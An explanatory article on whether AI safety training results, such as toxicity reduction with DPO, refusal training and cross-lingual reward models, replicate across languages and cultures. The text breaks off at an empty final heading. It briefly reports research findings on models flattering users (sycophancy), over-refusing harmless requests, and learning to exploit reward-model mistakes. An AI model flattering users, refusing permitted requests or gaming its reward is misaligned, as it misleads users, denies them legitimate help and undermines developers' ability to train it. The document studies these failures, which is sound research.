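# Do AI safety training results hold in other languages, cultures and domains?

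## Safety training results and what it means to replicate them

A large language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. This first stage, pretraining, gives the model most of its abilities. The model can also produce abuse, dangerous instructions and flattery, because the training text contains all of these. Developers therefore add safety training, which uses a much smaller set of examples to change how the model answers. Most published results on safety training come from English prompts, English training data and a fairly narrow pool of raters, the people who label or compare model answers. But the models have users in most of the world. Researchers study whether the results hold for those users through replication, a new test of a published result.

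### Four results from English

Toxicity reduction aims to make a model produce fewer insults, threats, slurs and similar abuse, usually as scored by an automatic classifier. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained GPT-2 medium, a small and now old model, on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. The model's toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

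Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers so that it favours the one raters preferred. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple form of it called DPO. The paper reported that, in models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or outperformed the established method at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single questions.

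Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, found that a few hundred safety demonstrations, 3% of the training examples, made a LLaMA model substantially safer. Too many demonstrations caused over-refusal, in which the model declined harmless requests that looked like harmful ones.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user when the facts or the situation call for disagreement. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) trained Google's Flan-PaLM models on artificial examples in which the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's opinion of it. The models then repeated the user's opinion up to 10.0% less often.

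These categories overlap because preference optimisation is a method and the other three are outcomes. Lee and colleagues, for example, used DPO to get their toxicity result.

### How a preference pair trains a model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers and a label marking the better answer. The established way to use such pairs, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has two steps. Developers first train a reward model on human preferences to score answers. They then adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Developers usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores, $p = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$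 converts any number into a probability.

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The penalised objective has a known best solution $\pi$, and rearranging that solution gives the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and is very expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the remainder into the Bradley–Terry formula yields the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

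$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, so the ratio $\rho(y)$ is above 1 for answers that training has made more likely and below 1 for those it has made less likely. The positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the training keeps the model close to that copy. The logarithms are natural.

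For example, the prompt might be an abusive half-sentence, with a calm continuation as $y_w$ and a slur as $y_l$. If the frozen copy gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.04, and $\beta$ is 0.5, the loss can be worked out by hand. (Whole answers have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter.) At the start the model and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.69$. After some training, the model gives the calm continuation a probability of 0.03 and the slur 0.01. The ratios are now 1.5 and 0.25, with logarithms of 0.41 and −1.39. The difference is 1.79, and multiplying it by $\beta$ gives 0.90. Since $\sigma(0.90)$ is 0.71, the loss has dropped to 0.34. The pair's weight in the next update has also dropped, from 0.5 to 0.29, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

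Two features of the formula matter for replication. First, if every pair is in English, no term refers to any other language, so training changes answers in Korean only because Korean and English share the parameters $\theta$. This is called cross-lingual transfer, an effect of training in one language that appears in a language the training did not use. Second, the raters affect the loss only by choosing which answer to label $y_w$. If they had preferred the other answer, the same trained model would have a loss of 1.24 on this pair instead of 0.34, and further training would push it toward that answer.

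### What a later test keeps and what it changes

A direct replication keeps the method the same. The strictest version, described in *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, matches even the time of day and the gender of the experimenter. An extension deliberately changes the language, culture, raters or domain. Psychologists would call most extensions "conceptual" replications. *Cross-Validation Approaches for Replicability in Psychology* gives the example of testing an effect found in monolingual people again in bilingual people. *The role of replication studies in ecology* treats the two types as ends of a continuum, which also suits research on language models. For example, Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, reused the English preference pairs of Lee and colleagues and much of their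 training recipe, but changed the models and tested in 17 languages.

Direct replication can repeat a flaw in the original experiment. *Explicating Exact versus Conceptual Replication* describes an effect in cognitive dissonance research that many laboratories reproduced over several decades, but that was misleading because every replication had the same design flaw. Similarly, if a toxicity classifier missed some kinds of toxic text, every rerun of the experiment with that classifier would miss them too.

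A later test can differ from the original study in several ways, and it helps to distinguish them because some often change together. The language can change in the training data, the test prompts or both. Local norms can change independently of language. A tester can translate an English prompt literally or write a localised prompt, one that fits local life and norms. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that translated English benchmarks represent culturally rooted harms poorly. The domain can also change, for example from general chat to medical advice.

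New raters may disagree with the old ones about which answer is better. Human judgements can also affect a study that collects no human comparisons. Lee and colleagues collected none and used software to generate the toxic half of each pair. But they steered that software with a classifier trained on 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic, so their data still depends on somebody's judgement of what counts as toxic.

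The same safety training can affect different models differently. After Wei and colleagues trained models to be less sycophantic, the larger models almost always rejected false sums, even when the user endorsed them, while the smallest model began to agree with the false sums every time. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) lists unsupported generalisation from one model to others as a pitfall in language-model security research. The effect of a model can also depend on the language. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) simulated groups of model agents and found that safety training reduced pathological group behaviour in English for all three models tested. In Japanese it increased such behaviour, but only in the Llama model. A Japanese study that tested only Llama would have suggested a much more general failure than there was.

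A scoring tool usually measures differently when the language changes, even if the software stays the same. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 studies, reports that Perspective API, the toxicity scorer that Lee and colleagues used, gives significantly different scores depending on the language. In 23 of the studies, at least some of the scoring was done by a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers, and these judges can also be weaker in some languages.

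### When a result counts as holding

Requiring identical scores would be too strict a test of replication, because scores often drop somewhat even when the language stays the same. *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* (2021) compared 549 pairs of original and repeated scores from studies that tried to keep conditions the same. Only 77 pairs (14%) matched exactly, and 60% of the scores that differed were worse the second time.

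A safety training result can reasonably be said to replicate if the effect has the same direction and roughly the same size, without a serious new drawback. It partly replicates if the effect is clearly smaller, appears in only some languages, or comes with a drawback the original did not have. One such drawback is a drop in language consistency, the share of answers given in the language of the prompt. A model that refuses Thai requests in English may look safe but be of little use to a Thai speaker. A result fails to replicate if the effect disappears or reverses. A test too small to distinguish these outcomes is inconclusive, though it is easy to mistake for a failure.

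The first kind of partial success, a smaller effect in the right direction, has fairly concrete causes. In Li and colleagues' experiments, toxicity fell across the 17 languages, but for one model it fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. They suggest that the model's internal representations of these languages line up less well with those of English, so training in English carries over less fully. Their larger models also improved less, very likely because the training method adjusted under 2% of the parameters.

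Different starting rates complicate the comparison further. Suppose safety training cuts the unsafe response rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, from 40% to 10% in English and from 60% to 30% in another language. Both rates fell by 30 points, so in one sense the result transferred in full. But the relative reduction was 75% in English and only 50% in the other language. After training, harmful requests in the other language also get harmful answers three times as often as those in English, which is probably the figure developers should care about most.

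### High-resource and low-resource languages

High-resource languages have a lot of digital text and tooling for training models, and low-resource languages have little. The most common classification comes from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes. It measures raw text by counting Wikipedia pages, and labelled data by counting entries in two large data catalogues.

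| Class | Resources | Examples | Languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Virtually no digital text | Dahalo, Warlpiri | 2,191 | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Some raw text, almost no labelled data | Bhojpuri, Navajo | 222 | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | A small set of labelled data | Zulu, Lao | 19 | 300 million |
| 3 | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | Indonesian, Hebrew | 28 | 1.1 billion |
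| 4 | Much raw text, less labelled data than class 5 | Russian, Korean | 18 | 1.6 billion |
| 5 | Much of both | English, Spanish, Japanese | 7 | 2.5 billion |

Under most definitions, classes 4 and 5 are high-resource and classes 0 to 2 are low-resource. Usage varies for class 3. Joshi and colleagues put Bengali there, but Mustafa and Wu (2026) note in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* that researchers commonly call it low-resource despite its roughly 230 million native speakers. They also distinguish a shortage of text from a shortage of tests, since a widely spoken language can have plenty of text but no safety benchmark of its own.

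The classes describe the data that existed for each language as of 2020, which only indirectly indicates what a given model was trained on. Korean is in class 4 but was among the three languages that improved least in the toxicity experiment above.

### How skewed the evidence is

The broadest count of safety papers is a survey by Yong and colleagues (2025). Krasnodębska and colleagues describe it as covering nearly 300 publications from the main computational linguistics conferences, selected by the words "safe" and "safety" in their abstracts. English-only papers rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while papers that covered other languages, with or without English, rose from 1 to 35. The gap widened from 5 papers a year to 83, although the share of papers covering other languages also grew, from one in seven to a little under a quarter.

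Safety datasets also favour English and other well-resourced languages. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets and found that 113 (78.5%) are only in English. Ten are only in Chinese, five each cover a single other language, and 16 cover English and at least one other language. One of those 16 covers 106 languages, but through machine translation from English. Work that aims to go beyond English still tends to focus on better-resourced languages. In the review by Krasnodębska and colleagues, 89.7% of the datasets include a class 5 language and 7.7% include a class 0 language. Mustafa and Wu found that only 7 of 27 safety benchmarks centre on low-resource languages.

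Of the studies that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed, 86% only benchmarked models, and very few retrained one. A benchmark can show that a finished model answers more harmful requests in Swahili than in English, but measuring how much of the safety training carried over requires comparing results from before and after that training.

Direct replications seem to be rarer still. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, checked a pilot sample of ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its central claim. A single coder reviewed the papers, and with only ten of them, the 95% interval for the rate runs from 0 to 27.8%. The measure also misses replications published after the original paper, so the true rate may be somewhat higher.

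Most of the available evidence therefore comes from extensions, whose failures are harder to interpret. If refusal training does nothing in Yoruba, the language may be the reason, or the English result may have been fragile. Rerunning the English condition alongside the new one distinguishes between these explanations but requires one more training run.

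## Reducing toxic text with English training data

Li and colleagues ran DPO on six multilingual models, using only the English pairs from the GPT-2 study, and toxicity across 17 languages fell substantially in every model. Before 2024, researchers had little reason to expect this result. Several teams had found that refusal training carried over poorly to other languages, and researchers usually reduced toxicity in a new language by translating English examples into it.

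### The original experiment

The test prompts came from RTP-LX, a multilingual benchmark of around 1,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. It mixes professional translations from English with prompts written by hand to provoke abuse specific to one culture. For each prompt, the model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Perspective API, a service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scored each continuation's toxicity from 0 to 1, and Li and colleagues set the threshold for toxic text at 0.5.

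Their most quoted figure is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic. This measure is strict. A model that wrote toxic text 1% of the time, independently of the prompt, would still fail on 22% of prompts because it gets 25 chances on each. The table gives the averages across the 17 languages.

| Model | Parameters | Before DPO | After DPO | Relative reduction |
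|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT | 1.3 billion | 46.8% | 3.9% | 92% |
| BLOOM | 1.7 billion | 45.6% | 6.3% | 86% |
| BLOOM | 7.1 billion | 49.2% | 14.5% | 71% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 21.4% | 61% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 64.2% | 20.1% | 69% |
| Aya-23 | 8 billion | 56.8% | 23.2% | 59% |

Li and colleagues also trained two copies of the smaller BLOOM model for the same number of steps, adjusting all the parameters in one and only a few in the other. The second copy stayed more toxic, which supports the view that the four larger models improved less because the training adjusted so few of their parameters.

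Toxicity in mGPT fell least in Hindi, Korean, Czech and Arabic, which are also the four of the 17 languages with the least text in the model's pretraining data. Toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish, Italian, Dutch and Swedish.

The training seems to have made mGPT's text less fluent. Its perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for another language model to predict, rose from 18.7 to 23.7. Li and colleagues argue that the prompts explain much of this rise, since the most natural way to continue an abusive sentence is with more abuse. The larger models' text also became less varied, but the larger BLOOM model did about as well as before on multiple-choice tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese.

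### How English pairs can affect Korean text

Li and colleagues also looked inside mGPT for an explanation. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, a vector $h$, and each of its layers adds something to that vector. Part of each layer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), consists of thousands of neurons. Neuron $j$ has a key vector $k_j$, which determines what it responds to, and a value vector $v_j$, which determines what it adds:

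$$\text{MLP}(h) = \sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = g(k_j \cdot h)$$

The function $g$ leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and maps strongly negative ones to roughly zero. A neuron whose key matches $h$ therefore has a high activation $a_j$ and adds a large multiple of its value vector. After the last layer, the model converts the resulting vector into probabilities for the next token, so each value vector makes certain tokens more likely.

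To find the neurons that promote toxic text, Li and colleagues first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell toxic from non-toxic English comments using only the model's internal vectors. They then picked the 100 neurons, out of 196,608, whose value vectors aligned most closely with the probe's toxic direction. Of these, 36 were active when the model continued toxic English prompts.

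Many of the 36 neurons worked across languages. A single value vector could promote words for sex in English, Malay, Spanish and Russian. The keys were multilingual too, since toxic prompts in many languages activated the same neurons as the English prompts. When Li and colleagues manually lowered the activations of all 36, the average toxicity score across the 17 languages dropped from 0.175 to 0.032. Raising just four of the activations made the model continue "I want to" with obscenities in Chinese, French and Spanish.

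After DPO, the 36 neurons were less active on toxic prompts in every language. On this account, training on the English pairs reduces the neurons' activation, and Korean text becomes less toxic because Korean prompts rely on the same neurons. The value vectors remain, so the model can still produce abuse if something activates them again.

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) dispute how much of the effect such neurons explain. Andrew Lee, the first author of the GPT-2 study, is a co-author. The team trained four models with DPO on the same English pairs. They then took each model as it was before DPO and set only its toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations. In GPT-2 medium, DPO had lowered the toxicity score from 0.545 to 0.210, but changing the toxic neurons alone lowered it only to 0.465, or 24% of the full reduction. The figure was 16.5% for Mistral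 and about 3% or less for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Most of the effect came from very small changes spread across all the neurons, some weakening the toxic direction and others strengthening its opposite.

The two findings are compatible. Li and colleagues chose how much to suppress the neurons, so their experiment shows that the neurons can control toxicity. Yang and colleagues changed the neurons by exactly as much as DPO does, which is a better test of how DPO works. But they tested only English and did not include mGPT, so it is unclear how much of the effect in other languages comes from the 36 neurons. Languages could also share the small, spread-out changes, and the general idea of shared machinery would then hold even if these specific neurons matter little.

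### What reappeared in a second laboratory

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2024), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, ran a near-direct replication of Li and colleagues' study, with several extensions. They tested seven instruction-tuned models (models already trained to follow requests) in 20 languages. Before any further training, three models often didn't respond in the language of the prompt (Llama 3 used it only 15% of the time), so the researchers trained only the other four. They measured toxicity with the same benchmark, classifier and number of continuations as Li and colleagues.

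Both studies tested Aya 23, so its results can be compared fairly directly. The toxicity score of the most toxic of 25 continuations, averaged over prompts and languages, fell from 0.559 to 0.303 in the original study and from 0.541 to 0.318 in the later one. The drops were similar even though the later study went through the training pairs only once, while Li and colleagues had allowed up to 20 passes in the original.

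Neplenbroek and colleagues also compared DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example texts without using rejected alternatives. They fine-tuned on the preferred texts from the same English pairs and, separately, on about 95,000 harmless online comments. All scores below are averages over languages other than English.

| Model | Before | DPO on the pairs | Fine-tuning on preferred halves | Fine-tuning on comments |
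|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 0.541 | 0.318 | 0.576 | 0.570 |
| Aya Expanse | 0.472 | 0.284 | 0.534 | 0.535 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.495 | 0.442 | 0.571 | 0.559 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.539 | 0.341 | 0.566 | 0.571 |

DPO reduced toxicity in all four models, though only by 11% in Gemma 2. Supervised fine-tuning on the preferred half of the same pairs increased it in all four, so the content of the examples can't be the whole explanation. The difference is probably that DPO also uses the rejected half of each pair, which makes toxic continuations less probable. Supervised fine-tuning only makes polite ones more probable. This would explain why it didn't reduce toxicity, but it is less clear why toxicity went up.

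Two people read a sample of the continuations and found that models fine-tuned on the preferred text in each pair wrote the most explicit slurs. The DPO models more often treated the abusive prompt as a quotation and continued it as a news story, and one turned a rant into a news item about a Canadian family.

### Answers in the wrong language

Neplenbroek and colleagues illustrate the main drawback with a German prompt. Before the English training, Llama 3.1 continued the prompt with abuse in German. Afterward, its continuation was non-toxic but no longer in German.

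Researchers measured language consistency by giving the models up to 1,000 harmless sentences per language, such as "The door was already open", and running an automatic language detector on the continuations. A continuation counted as consistent only if every sentence in it was in the language of the prompt. Before training, 81% of Llama 3.1's continuations were consistent, compared with 72% and 75% for the two Aya models. DPO made Llama 3.1 less consistent. The Aya models stayed consistent but became less fluent. Supervised fine-tuning on English text also reduced language consistency, so the problem seems to come from training only in English rather than from DPO.

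Switching to English does not account for the drop in toxicity. Neplenbroek and colleagues scored only the continuations in the language of the prompt, and including the others made little difference. The Aya models also became much less toxic without switching languages more often. The original result therefore partly replicates by the standard set out earlier. Toxicity did fall, but these models also lost some language ability. Li and colleagues measured fluency and variety but not language consistency, so their models may have had the same problem.

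The later study by Neplenbroek and colleagues also found that training made the Aya models less fluent even when the prompts were harmless sentences, so at least part of the loss is a general decline in how well the models write. This casts some doubt on Li and colleagues' suggestion that fluency falls because polite text looks surprising after an abusive prompt.

Variety fell after DPO in the larger models of the original experiment but rose in the later one. The studies measured it differently, however. Li and colleagues counted how many of the words and phrases in a continuation were distinct, while Neplenbroek and colleagues counted only distinct words that were not already in the prompt. A model that stopped repeating its prompt would improve on the second measure but not necessarily on the first.

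### Predicting which languages benefit

Li and colleagues proposed using sentence retrieval to predict how well English training will reduce toxicity in other languages. They took 200 toxic prompts available in every language and measured how often they could find the English version of a sentence using the model's internal vector for, say, the Korean version. Toxicity tended to fall more in languages where retrieval was more accurate. The correlation was 0.73 for mGPT and between 0.59 and 0.78 for three other models. These correlations are strong, but with only about 17 languages, the 95% interval around 0.73 runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.9.

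Neplenbroek and colleagues could not reproduce the pattern consistently. They used a related measure, the average similarity between the vectors for English sentences and their translations. It predicted the reduction in toxicity well for the version of Gemma 2 without instruction tuning (a correlation of 0.67) but poorly for Llama 3.1. In Aya Expanse, the languages most similar to English tended to improve less. A better predictor was each language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, which was their stand-in for the models' undisclosed pretraining data. Its correlation with the reduction was between 0.30 and 0.60 for the Gemma and Llama models, and close to zero for the Aya models.

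These two explanations overlap more than the disagreement suggests. A model trained on more Spanish than Hindi will probably also represent Spanish more similarly to English than it does Hindi, and a comparison of 17 languages can hardly separate the two causes. The Aya models may be an exception because their developers deliberately trained them on 23 languages, including 16 of the 17 in the toxicity test. The amount of each language in Common Crawl is probably a poor guide to their training data.

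Both predictors can also fail for individual languages. Dutch was in the group that improved most in mGPT, but Neplenbroek and colleagues found little improvement in Dutch on average across their models. Neither predictor seems reliable enough to replace a test in the language itself.

### Results with other training methods

Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad!*, returned to supervised fine-tuning and varied the training language. They trained each of four models on 300 neutral sentences in one language at a time and then measured toxicity in seven languages. In Aya Expanse, training on Spanish lowered the average score from 23.1 to 12.6 on a 100-point scale, and training on German lowered it to 13.7. Training on English raised it slightly, to 25.0. Nearly all of that increase came from Russian, where toxicity rose by 12.9 points, while the average for the other languages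 barely changed. (The discussion in the paper gives English a reduction of 2.34 points, but in the table of results this figure belongs to Arabic.)

Beniwal and colleagues attribute the differences to shared scripts and to each language's share of the pretraining data. This explanation fits the results for Spanish and German but not for English, which uses the same script and presumably had at least as much data. They also report that training on Indo-European languages works better, yet training Aya Expanse on Hindi, an Indo-European language, raised average toxicity by 9.6 points. Because there were only 300 sentences per language, some of these differences may be due to chance in which sentences were used.

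Still, two separate teams have found that supervised fine-tuning on English text does not make Aya Expanse less toxic. The good results for Spanish and German suggest that supervised fine-tuning can work with other data, so DPO may not be the only method that reduces toxicity.

Knowledge editing, which changes a small part of a model to alter its response to a particular input, has transferred worse. In *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) edited six models in English and tested them in eight other languages. The edits mostly failed to carry over, with the main exception being Qwen2-7B under one of the two editing methods. But unlike the tests above, theirs used requests for dangerous instructions, such as how to hack a cash machine, and the goal was a refusal. Edits made in the target language often worked badly too, especially in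 Bengali and Hindi, so poor transfer between languages was only part of the problem.

They also identified an error that could affect any study of this kind. Some heavily edited models answered harmful requests by repeating a single word ("Car. Car. Car."), and the automatic judge counted this as safe. At one strong setting, Llama 3, Mistral and Ministral produced almost nothing else. A low toxicity score alone therefore does not show that a model still writes usable text. The error is unlikely to explain the DPO results, since Li and colleagues found that the perplexity of mGPT's text before and after training largely overlapped.

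*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that safety transfers unreliably between languages. That is fair for knowledge editing and supervised fine-tuning, but it seems too pessimistic for DPO in well-resourced languages, where two teams got nearly the same reduction in toxicity in the same model.

### Dependence on one classifier

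The three studies that measured toxic continuations across languages all relied on Perspective API. It supports 18 languages, which is why the DPO experiments covered only 17. Li and colleagues describe their languages as high- and mid-resource, so the results provide almost no evidence about low-resource languages such as Zulu or Lao.

In English, at least, the effect does not depend on scoring with Perspective API, as Lee and colleagues did. Yang and colleagues also found a large drop in toxicity when they scored GPT-2 medium with Detoxify, an open classifier. However, this result provides limited independent support, because Detoxify was trained on comments published by Jigsaw. Jigsaw's comments were also used to train the classifier that Lee and colleagues used to generate toxic examples and the probe that Li and colleagues used to find toxic neurons. An insult that Jigsaw's raters did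 not recognise could therefore be missing from the training pairs, the explanation based on toxic neurons and the final score.

Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity, is known to handle local insults poorly. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. They cite one test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. They also cite evidence that the service rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

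Errors like these could distort the comparison between languages in either direction. If Perspective API misses much of the abuse in Hindi, Hindi scores start too low and have less room to fall, which could make the training look less effective than it was. But if English training doesn't reduce insults specific to Hindi, and the classifier misses those insults, the training will look more effective than it was. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not analyse how much culture-specific toxicity their method removed.

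A classifier can also flag harmless text. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API wrongly scores African-American English and reclaimed slurs as toxic. A model that learned to avoid ordinary dialect would then appear safer. The 2026 survey warns of this and recommends testing whether models can still write in dialects and mixed languages after training. None of the experiments above included such a test.

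The scores also change over time, because Jigsaw retrained the service without publishing version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, the English dataset behind RTP-LX, with a later version and found 49% fewer prompts labelled toxic, although the text was identical. It is therefore safe to compare a model's scores before and after training only if both come from the same period. Scores from papers written a year apart shouldn't be compared, and this applies even to the close match for Aya 23.

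Researchers will soon be unable to repeat these measurements exactly. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective API stopped accepting requests for access after February and will run until December 31, 2026. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, so that researchers can compare new classifiers with it. They found no adequate replacement. Detoxify covers only seven languages, and OpenAI's moderation service can change without notice, much as Perspective API did. Newer safety classifiers such as Llama Guard let users write their own definition of toxicity, which would help researchers account for local norms but would make studies harder to compare.

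For new work, they recommend human labels where possible. Here that would mean asking native speakers to label a sample of Hindi or Korean continuations from before and after the English training, without telling them which were which.

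## Using a reward model in a language it was not trained on

The toxicity experiments trained models directly on English preference pairs. Developers can also train a separate reward model on English preferences and use its scores to improve answers in other languages. The main advantage is that they avoid collecting human comparisons separately for dozens of languages, which would be very expensive. A reward model needs many comparisons, and developers ideally collect new ones periodically, because a language model in training gradually learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

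Developers commonly use the scores in three ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes several answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score, but the model doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, the scores guide further training. For DPO, developers build training data by pairing a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one.

Using an English reward model on Spanish answers assumes that what makes an answer good is much the same in both languages. It also assumes that the reward model can interpret Spanish, which is plausible because developers usually build reward models from language models pretrained on many languages.

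### Summaries and dialogue

In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model in each of six languages for summarisation and three for dialogue, then used each one in the other languages. Judges compared the resulting answers with those the same language model gave without the reward model, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

Human raters preferred Spanish summaries produced using an English reward model in 67.4% of comparisons for best-of-n and 65.9% for reinforcement learning. The highest rate was 71.4%, for English dialogue with a Spanish reward model. For Spanish dialogue with an English reward model, the rate was 52.0%. Raters made about 100 comparisons for each best-of-n result, so the 95% interval for the 52.0% figure is roughly 42% to 62%, and it is unclear whether Spanish dialogue improved at all. The headline figure of over 70% therefore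 comes from applying a Spanish reward model to English, whereas most developers need to apply an English reward model to other languages.

A reward model trained in another language sometimes worked better than one trained in the target language. The human comparisons are too few to establish this, but two model judges, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, compared many more answers. For best-of-n summaries, both judges gave the English reward model a higher win rate than the target-language one in all five other languages. In Russian, for example, the rates were 70.7% and 63.6% with PaLM 2 as the judge. The English reward model had 14,031 training examples and the others only about 8,000 each, which may explain some of its lead. But the Turkish reward model also beat the German one on German summaries, although it had slightly less training data.

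Wu and colleagues suggest that reward models pick up accidental patterns in their training data. If German raters happened to like summaries containing a certain word, the German reward model may score that word highly, and best-of-n will then select poor summaries that contain it. A reward model trained in English is less likely to have learned this pattern. To check this explanation, they tried to predict the reward models' scores from word counts alone. Word counts explained slightly more of the variation when a reward model scored its own language (65%) than when it scored another (63%), which is fairly weak evidence for the explanation.

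### English preferences and translated copies

In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2024) machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, and trained reward models on each version. They tested the models on translations of RewardBench, an English benchmark that gives a better and a worse answer for each prompt. A reward model is correct if it scores the better answer higher, so guessing would get 50%. The table shows the English reward models' lead in percentage points, for models built from Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5.

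| Test language | Overall, Llama | Overall, Qwen | Safety only, Llama | Safety only, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 4.3 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 3.5 |
| Italian | 6.0 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Korean | 4.3 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.5 |

The English reward models' overall lead depends partly on the benchmark's reasoning category, which includes programming and mathematics. In Chinese, they led by 26.7 and 16.9 points in reasoning but trailed by 14.0 and 11.1 points in ordinary chat. Without the reasoning category, the Chinese reward models would be ahead on average by 2 to 3 points.

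The comparison also favours English because the other reward models were trained on machine-translated text. It shows that English preferences work better than translated copies of them, but not that they work better than preferences collected from Korean speakers. Wu and colleagues' comparison is fairer because they used ratings people gave in each language.

Hong and colleagues also used their reward models to choose DPO pairs for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When a model judged the results, the English reward model did at least as well as the local one in all four languages, and it raised the win rate in Spanish by 9.3 points.

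### Smaller safety gains in low-resource languages

The results for safety training were much less encouraging in *The Language Barrier* by Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024). They translated an English preference dataset and trained Llama 2 on five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). They first fine-tuned the model on safe answers, then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on all ten languages. The table shows what share of the relevant answers to harmful requests were harmful, as judged by GPT-4.

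| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| After reinforcement learning as well | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 | 35.6% | 57.0% |

Fine-tuning lowered the rate by 20 points in the high-resource languages and about 10 in the low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning then undid much of this improvement in both groups. The reward model was probably the cause. It picked the better answer 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones. The second figure is no better than guessing, so reinforcement learning in languages such as Hausa or Kamba was training on an almost random signal.

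These rates exclude irrelevant answers, such as nonsense or a repetition of the prompt, so they are not quite the unsafe response rate used elsewhere. Before safety training, only about a third of answers were relevant in high-resource languages and a quarter in low-resource ones. Multiplying the average harmful rate by the average share of relevant answers suggests that fine-tuning barely changed how often the model gave harmful answers in low-resource languages, at about 20% of all answers both before and after.

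The reward model can't be the only problem, because fine-tuning didn't use one and still helped the low-resource languages less. Shen and colleagues blame the shortage of low-resource text in pretraining. But when they repeated the fine-tuning on a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, the harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both high- and low-resource languages, so the gap stayed the same. Translation errors are another possible cause. The same machine translator produced the training data and the test prompts and translated the answers back into English for GPT-4, and it probably made more mistakes in Kamba than in French.

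### How both findings can be true

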